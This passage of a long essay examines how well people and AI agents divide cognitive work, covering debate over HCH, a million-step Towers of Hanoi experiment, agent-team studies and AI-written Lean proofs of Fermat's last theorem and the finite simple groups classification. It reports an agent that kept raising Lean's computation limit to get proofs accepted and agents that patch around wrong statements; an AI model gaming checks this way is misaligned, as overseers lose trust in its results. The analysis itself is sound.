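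The experts who wrote the subclaims had read the whole review. The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces, but not whether they can divide one into pieces without reading all of it.

### Wentworth's case against dividing thought

Wentworth thought the relay had only confirmed what was already clear from how companies work. In a 2022 essay, which he described as an uncharitable statement of his intuitions and not his considered view, he argued that anybody who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people divide cognitive work badly. For example, he expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than an owner who knows what it should achieve working with a lawyer who knows how to write it, even though people have had centuries and plenty of incentive to close the gap.

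His earlier essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* offers an explanation. Wentworth uses "interface" for anything that translates between how a system works and what people want from it. He borrows an example from the designer Don Norman, whose refrigerator had one control labeled for the freezer and another for fresh food. One control actually set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control changed both temperatures.

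People have the same trouble with one another. Wentworth once listened to a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about moving one item to the top of a web page. The designer wanted everything else to stay where it was, and the engineer insisted that everything else would move down. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down, and neither knew this difference mattered.

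Wentworth points to how much people pay lawyers, accountants and programmers to deal with complicated systems for them, and infers that good interfaces are scarce. The fees show that such help is valuable, though licensing rules also raise the pay of some professions. He grants that people have divided some kinds of work well, as in production lines and competitive markets in standard goods. But he objects that an alignment plan built on dividing the work needs nearly every problem to be divisible, because one indivisible problem can ruin the rest of the plan.

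An engineer who commented on the 2022 essay gave a reason to expect such pieces. The engineer wrote that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain their work to one another. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and nobody will see this unless one person understands both. The engineer expected a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, to fail completely.

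### Would copies with shared aims do better?

Wei Dai, who doubts HCH for other reasons, replied that firms are a poor guide to it. Employees have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, and their labor is expensive. The copies in an HCH tree would all have the same aims, and adding coordinators would cost nothing. He pointed out that economists attribute most inefficiencies within and between firms to conflicts of interest. In their models, those inefficiencies largely disappear if everyone wants the same thing.

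Wentworth answered that credit assignment, which means working out which contributions led to a result and how much each was worth, would still be hard. Employees who want promotion have reasons to distort it, but honest people also find it difficult. Prices help even people who share a goal with this, because they carry information about what things cost others. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

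Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID, and the negotiations largely stopped. The story shows that shared aims don't remove the work of finding out what other people know. It also supports Dai, since a simple rule solved most of the problem and copies could adopt the same rule.

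Shah added that a system made of copies needs to work out a good protocol only once, whereas every new employee has to learn a firm's protocol. Wentworth accepted this and wanted researchers to test it on people. He was less impressed by the tree's enormous size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he worried that a large tree would select for persuasive messages. If one worker in a million produces a wrong but compelling argument that seems urgent for the person at the top to hear, a tree of a billion workers contains a thousand such arguments, and the most compelling ones will travel furthest even if every worker is honest.

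A commenter in the same discussion was much more optimistic about dividing up mathematics than about dividing up work that involves the real world. That seems right for mathematics with settled definitions, because a lemma specifies exactly what its user can rely on and a proof shows that it holds. The web designer's request came with neither an exact specification nor a proof.

### A million moves without an error

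Puzzles with exact rules share some of these advantages. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the Towers of Hanoi among calls to a small language model. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle in one go usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but their success rate drops to zero with more.

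Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle one move per call. Each prompt gave the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A program repeated the call for each move until one answer had at least three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or too long, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

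The effect of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes agree. Then the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is:

| Lead needed to win a vote | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
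| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Voting works best on small pieces, because two long answers rarely match exactly. In the paper's model, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would make the whole solution about 15,000 times as expensive. As with Simon's watchmakers, a failure in a small piece wastes little work.

Voting helps less when workers make the same mistake. One move needed 18 rounds of voting because some calls read the disks on a peg in the wrong order and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. If most calls had done this, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

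People divided the work and supplied the rule. The puzzle also makes work unusually easy to hand over, because the next worker needs only the position and the last move. That message is as short after half a million moves as it was at the start. The relay players had no such summary of a half-finished program, so their notes kept growing.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

Less tidy tasks also get harder as they get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents on progressively longer tasks, which the agents did not divide up. In one group of tasks that involved acting in a physical setting, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93 percent to 41, 26 and finally 7 percent as the tasks got longer.

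*SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on business tasks built by combining skills, the longest about 16 times the size of the shortest. All five did worse on the longest tasks, but the decline depended on the type of work. Three still completed more than half of the longest tasks in two of the seven business settings, but all five failed every one of the longest tasks in two others, research and factory operations. A model could reach most of the local goals within a task and still fail the task.

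Models reason less well when they have more text in their context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) therefore recommends giving self-contained subtasks to separate workers so that no single worker has to read too much, though this has drawbacks. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that decides for itself how to split a user's request into an ordered list of subtasks. Later workers get the accumulated results without the full record of how earlier workers reached them. This is a form of information hiding, and it can fail if a later worker needs something from the record.

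Dividing the work can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, organized by the researchers, in 260 setups with equal amounts of computing. Teams without a central coordinator did 9.2 percent better than single agents at searching the web, which is easy to do in parallel. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than single agents on planning tasks, where each step constrains the next. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

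The Towers of Hanoi is also a planning task in which each step constrains the next, but dividing the work made it solvable. This is probably because Meyerson's workers started with a correct plan and a complete description of the position, and the program could collect as many votes as it needed. The planning teams had to use part of a fixed budget to keep one another informed.

### Letting the system find the division

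Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and plans) from execution (carrying them out). They designed the main experiment to test execution alone. In a smaller experiment, the system also had to divide the problem. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system then repeated the process on each part. To multiply 48,213 by 60,597, for example, it might multiply 48,213 by 60,000 and by 597 and add the results.

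With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers, more than a single call could. Nobody told it where to split the problems, so this is better evidence that a model can find a split than the million-move result is. But textbooks give many ways to break up a multiplication, and the model only had to recall one. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no good split, or have one that would take too much computing to find.

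The relay came closest to requiring new concepts, because several of its puzzles become easy once somebody defines the right quantity, such as w(n, m). Even there, a failed relay could mean that nobody found the definition, that the next player didn't understand it, or that the code had a bug. The 41-player relay failed even though its players had a good way to represent the numbers.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same puzzle to three groups. People in the first group would work alone for several hours. The second group would have the same total time, split into ten-minute turns. The third would work in the same turns but would also be given the key definition. If only the second group failed, short turns would have prevented people from finding the definition but not from using it. Researchers would have to choose a definition that the participants didn't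 already know, which is much harder to ensure with a language model than with a volunteer.

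## AI agent teams and AI-written mathematics in 2026

Two projects in 2026 came close to giving workers the key definitions in advance. Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math each had a team of AI agents write a Lean version of a famous published proof. Anthropic's agents finished Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, and Axiom's finished the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The published proofs supplied the main ideas, but the agents still had to divide the work and turn those ideas into definitions that Lean accepts.

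### Fermat's last theorem in 11 days

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a team of Claude agents started writing a proof in Lean on August 7, 2026. People wrote no mathematics for it and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

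The agents therefore chose the subtasks themselves, but their plan came from a 1990s account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. They also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects run by people.

Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents had some initial success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborating on Lean proofs that researchers at Columbia University designed with colleagues elsewhere.

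Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents sharing a set of files interfere with one another's edits, and that a change in one file can make Lean recheck everything that depends on it. The Prove2Me platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after it is added. A proof may use any other statement on the platform, including one that nobody has proved yet. The liquid tensor team had used placeholders in much the same way.

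Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about cubes. If more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube are picked, at least one of them shares an edge with √n or more of the other picked corners. In an ordinary cube, for example, any five corners include one with at least two neighbors among the other four.

The proof uses a table with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if an edge joins the two corners, and 0 if not. A number λ is an eigenvalue of the table if multiplying some list of values, not all zero, by the table has the same effect as multiplying the list by λ. The theorem follows from three statements:

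1. One can choose the signs so that half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues equal √n and the other half equal −√n.
2. If one keeps only m of a table's N rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller table is at least as large as the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
3. The largest eigenvalue is never more than the largest number of neighbors that any corner has.

If 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners are picked, then N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th eigenvalue is still √n. The smaller table therefore has an eigenvalue of at least √n, so some picked corner has at least √n picked neighbors.

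An agent can prove any of the three statements without downloading the main theorem or knowing what the statement is for. Once all three have proofs, the platform marks the main theorem as proved. Nobody can change the statements in the meantime, so the proofs are certain to fit together.

The pieces may still be false. While working on the cube theorem, one agent built part of its proof on a statement that another agent then disproved, and had to submit a corrected version that added a missing condition. In the Fermat run, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a lemma that another had approved after canceling a common factor where this isn't allowed. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2 o'clock, although 1 and 7 are different hours. Another false lemma passed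 one review because the reviewer argued in general terms, and a second agent caught it by computing a specific case.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform was the only thing that changed between failure and success. But Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison, and Chen and colleagues are more cautious about other projects on the platform. In one of these, six agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for a textbook in 13 days. A few months earlier, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues had used 30,000 agents on a shared code base to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook in a week (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). The six agents had both a better platform and newer models, and nobody has tested how much each contributed.

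### What the agents did not share

The Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems on the platform and about 533,000 helper lemmas inside their proofs, an average of about 18 per theorem. Claude assessed the result at Anthropic's request about two weeks after the run and found that roughly two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another proof file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Isolating each proof let the agents work without disturbing one another, but it also kept them from using one another's helper lemmas.

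Some definitions are also narrower than a mathematician would want. The proof is about elliptic curves, and many equations can describe the same curve. For example, y² = x³ + 1 and y² = x³ + 64 describe the same curve, because multiplying x by 4 and y by 8 turns solutions of the first equation into solutions of the second. The agents defined two central properties of these curves, modularity and semistability, for a chosen equation. Anyone who has a different equation for the same curve may have to show that the property carries over before using the theorems. Buzzard's group had a similar problem when a lemma about localizations covered only one way of constructing them.

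The restricted definitions do not weaken the result, because Fermat's last theorem involves only whole numbers and powers. People could check what the statement means without reading thousands of definitions, which the liquid tensor team could not do with its theorem. Independent checking programs then accepted the whole proof.

Kevin Buzzard, who has led a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on. The Next Web reports that he also wrote that the formalization "adds nothing" to the mathematics. None of the formalization can enter Mathlib as it stands. The library already has about 3,000 open proposals, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor.

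### The classification of finite simple groups

Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, and about 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents turned the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

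People divided up more of the work than in the Fermat run. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, engineers and mathematicians first split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents then divided the difficult arguments further. Other agents searched for existing results or wrote Lean, and an agent that needed an unproved fact could hand it to another agent to prove. They all added their work to one code base, and soon they were writing faster than Lean could recheck the dependencies, so Axiom's engineers had to build a new caching system.

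An earlier project shows another limit on working in parallel. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system with which a team based mainly at Tsinghua University formalized four theorems from the classification in about seven months. The system worked on independent tasks in parallel but changed results one at a time if they could affect the whole project. This made it 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. It also had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic sources, and it referred doubtful points to people.

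Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to identify a group from the structure of its subgroups. In a 1986 proof, John Walter claimed that applying a certain operation to a group in a particular family always gives a group in the same family. The agents found that applying it to the group PSL₂(49) gives a group explicitly excluded from the family.

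Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who both worked on the original classification. According to Huxiu, people worked out a new route from a theory Solomon proposed in 1976, and the agents proved the new theorem it required, called "preservation of simple tops". The new route gives the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the form the classification needs, so the mistake does not affect the results that depend on the theorem.

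Once the agents had found the gap, anyone could state exactly what was missing and recognize a repair. The idea for the repair came from a fifty-year-old theory and from people who had spent decades in the field. Proving the new theorem was then a well-defined job for the agents.

### New theorems and new concepts

AI systems also solved open problems in 2026, with no finished proof to follow. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, for example, combined tools that number theorists already had. In August, according to The Next Web, Timothy Gowers argued that the widely quoted AI results were counterexamples, not proofs. Axiom's agents produced an exception in October, when they proved a new theorem.

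However, a proof or counterexample need not contain a concept that other people can use. Dirichlet proved his theorem on primes without a general notion of a character, which later mathematicians supplied. Showing that an AI proof has introduced a useful concept would require later work that uses the proof's definitions without revisiting its argument. There has been little time for such work on results that are only weeks or months old. AI-written Lean libraries can provide some evidence sooner, because a program can count how often one part of a library uses another.

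### Lean Census

Asher and Pellegrino counted such things in seven libraries. They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it, and AI-generated if AI writes it with little or no line-by-line human review. The human-written libraries are Mathlib, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics). The AI-generated ones are FormalFrontier (a collection of 44 libraries), CSLib Frontier (built on CSLib), Meta's Atlas, and Tau Ceti, where AI agents write and review the code while people control the roadmaps.

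Several of the measures bear on interfaces:

- Inline facts, as before, are those proved inside a longer proof instead of as separate lemmas.
- A private declaration is a definition or theorem that no other file can use.
- An instance tells Lean that an object has some general structure. If Lean knows that the integers form a ring, for example, it can apply every theorem about rings to them.
- "Text used once" is the share of a library's text in declarations that exactly one other declaration uses.
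- An explicit unfolding is a step in a proof that opens up a definition.

| Library | Reviewed by people? | Lines | Inline facts per theorem | Private | Instances | Text used once | Unfoldings per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | yes | 2.4 million | 0.21 | 1.1% | 10.7% | 31% | 0.01 |
| CSLib | yes | 49,000 | 0.31 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 36% | 0.01 |
| PhysLib | yes | 207,000 | 0.64 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 43% | 0.03 |
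| FormalFrontier | no | 713,000 | 0.81 | 17.2% | 2.7% | 37% | 0.01 |
| Tau Ceti | no | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 14.0% | 3.2% | 42% | 0.01 |
| CSLib Frontier | no | 1.8 million | 1.61 | 18.7% | 0.8% | 51% | 0.10 |
| Atlas | no | 1.8 million | 3.22 | 37.1% | 1.2% | 61% | 0.14 |

Every AI-generated library has more inline facts, more private declarations and fewer instances than any of the human-written ones. The two groups overlap in the last two columns. Unfolding is the closest of these measures to a leak, and FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti score about the same as Mathlib on it. The count doesn't show which unfoldings were avoidable, though. Proving a definition's basic properties requires unfolding it, and Asher and Pellegrino would have to analyze each proof more closely to find the cases where an existing lemma would have worked instead.

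Private declarations can be reasonable, since Parnas recommended hiding helper functions. They become a problem when a hidden lemma is useful elsewhere and other authors have to prove it again, as the Fermat agents often did.

Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs helps to separate authorship from purpose. Tau Ceti is the AI-generated library closest to the archive in the number of inline facts:

| | Mathlib | One-off proofs by Mathlib's community | Tau Ceti |
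|---|---|---|---|
| Inline facts per theorem | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with at least one inline fact | 10% | 31% | 30% |
| Private declarations | 1.1% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| Instances | 10.7% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 19% | 44% |

Users have to supply an explicit argument by hand each time they apply a theorem. People who write a proof for its own sake have almost the same figures as Tau Ceti's agents in the first two rows, but they are much closer to Mathlib on private declarations and explicit arguments. Their share of instances is lower than Mathlib's but within the range of the human-written libraries, unlike Tau Ceti's. So a library's purpose may explain why AI proofs contain so many inline facts, but it doesn't explain the choices that determine how easily others can use the results.

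Differences in purpose may not fully explain even the excess of inline facts in AI libraries. The excess isn't concentrated in final results that nothing else uses, as it should be if AI libraries had more inline facts only because they contain many such results. In Atlas, theorems that other declarations use have 3.47 inline facts on average, and unused theorems have 2.17. Mathlib shows the same pattern at a much lower level, with averages of 0.28 and 0.09.

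Asher and Pellegrino do not claim to have measured the effect of AI authorship. They had few libraries to compare and did not control for subject, although the average number of inline facts varies by a factor of seventeen among Mathlib's own areas. Mathlib is also older, and its contributors have refactored it for years. Asher and Pellegrino count a one-line inline fact the same as a long one. They have not tested whether refactoring a library moves its figures toward Mathlib's, as it should if the measures track quality. They chose their main measures from several dozen because these showed the differences best.

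AI does better on some of the other measures. Only 30 percent of Tau Ceti's definitions have fewer than three theorems about them, compared with 57 percent of Mathlib's. But a definition with many theorems about it does not necessarily have a good interface, as one expert found by reading the code.

### An expert review of 62 definitions

*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) studies an AI-written proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which says that certain groups attached to a space are zero above the space's dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement in Lean using only definitions from Mathlib, and gave Claude Code a textbook proof. After nine days of active work, it had completed a formal proof of about 5,000 lines. One of them, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the proof as a contribution to a library.

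The expert judged only one of the agent's 62 definitions to be well done. That definition extended a construction in Mathlib from open sets to closed sets, so the agent probably had a model to copy. Many of the others did little more than name something that one proof needed. One named the statement that a number is less than the dimension of a space, even though the statement is shorter to write than the name. The new name also stopped Lean's automatic simplification from recognizing the statement. Another definition was equivalent to one already in Mathlib, but its name referred to three things unrelated to it.

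Agents then spent about two weeks responding to the review, and the expert read the result. The agents had handled specific requests well. For example, the expert had noticed that several theorems about sequences built in one particular way were true for a much larger class, and the agents generalized all of them, even when this meant changing a lot of code. When asked to look for similar improvements on their own, they found almost nothing useful, and their definitions had not noticeably improved.

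The review also called for an interface to cohomology, the theory of the groups in the theorem. Instead of repeatedly going back to its definition, the agents now collected facts about it in a single file, which made the later proofs much cleaner. But they added a new lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. Ilin and Nugent would have looked for a few important properties from which users could derive the rest, as in the list for the real numbers. The agents did better with dimension, a much simpler concept.

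Ilin and Nugent think the successful requests all let a worker tell when the job was finished. Nobody can check in the same way whether a definition will suit proofs that no one has thought of yet. Choosing definitions was hard to delegate, even though the agents had a complete proof, a written review and two weeks.

The agent did divide its work better when one of the authors told it to use Lean's normal computation limit. Lean stops checking a step when it reaches this limit, and the agent had kept raising it to get large proofs accepted. After the instruction, the number of gaps in the project rose from 3 to 24, and the agent recovered partly by splitting large proofs into named lemmas. In the Fermat proof, about 11,700 files still set their own limits.

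A bad definition can also waste other agents' time. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition at the end of a long definition. During a later proof, an agent failed repeatedly because it couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. The paper reports that agents who inherit a wrong statement tend to patch around it, and that a human expert had to trace such problems to their source. In this case the difficulty came from an existing concept that was wrong, whereas Asvin G. treats being stuck as a sign of a missing concept.

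Ilin and Nugent studied one theorem, using models from the spring of 2026. The reviewer was also an author, and they did not ask people to formalize the same theorem under the same conditions. Both later contributed to Axiom's work on the classification of finite simple groups, according to the project's site (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

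### Extracting lemmas automatically

If useful facts are buried in long AI proofs, another program might be able to extract them. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) picks out meaningful fragments of a finished proof, designs a more general helper lemma for each, proves the lemmas, and rebuilds the original proof around them. Because these stages are separate, no agent has to design a lemma and fix Lean errors at the same time.

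Suppose a proof shows that 7 divides 7a + 14b for two particular numbers a and b. Copying this step into a separate lemma would let other proofs use it, but few people would need it. A more general lemma is that any number dividing both u and v also divides any sum of their multiples. Finding the general version is part of the design stage, and it takes the same kind of judgment that Ilin and Nugent's agents rarely made unless specifically asked.

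The method beat a strong baseline on AI-written proofs of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The clearest gains were in the design of lemma statements, the organization of the proofs, reuse and readability. This is encouraging, but competition problems are mostly self-contained, so the test barely measures whether the lemmas would help prove a different theorem. Asher and Pellegrino cite a less encouraging 2024 study, in which Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that two systems for building libraries of lemmas or functions rarely reused what they had made.

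Extracting lemmas also leaves the definitions unchanged. A program can recognize a step that two proofs share, but the agents in the vanishing proof needed someone to see that a construction for one kind of object should cover many others.

### Could the gap close?

AI may be better at dividing work than at designing interfaces. Alternatively, the agents may have written weak interfaces because nobody gave them a good reason to write better ones. A team that wants a proof of Fermat's last theorem gains little from a definition that suits some other theorem, and contributors to a young library have not had time to consolidate it as Mathlib's contributors have. If developers train models mainly on whether Lean accepts a proof, the models also have little chance to learn what makes a definition useful later.

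A test with Euclid's *Elements* removes some of these differences. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had language models reprove all 465 propositions in the *Elements*, citing only what was available within Euclid's system. The models tended to build long chains from basic tools where Euclid would cite a later, more powerful result. In their citations, proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and changing the prompt did not remove the tendency. The age of the library can't explain this, because the useful results were already there. The models' training could still explain it. The task could too, because the models proved each proposition independently.

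Purpose and age probably account for much of the difference in how AI proofs are organized. They explain the definitions in the vanishing proof less well, because the expert explicitly asked for reusable code and the definitions still did not improve. The better result with dimension suggests that agents can design a decent interface when the concept is simple and the request is specific enough. It is unclear whether newer models need less help. The size of the Fermat proof doesn't settle this, because definitions that work for one enormous proof can still be awkward in the next.

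Prove2Me credits agents whenever another proof imports one of their statements, which gives them a reason to write statements that others can use. It also lets them search the library by plain-language descriptions. Ilin and Nugent accept that a large collection of narrow lemmas could be useful to agents that can search all of it, although people need a smaller, carefully chosen set. But agents would still have to maintain the collection. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26 percent of its proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.
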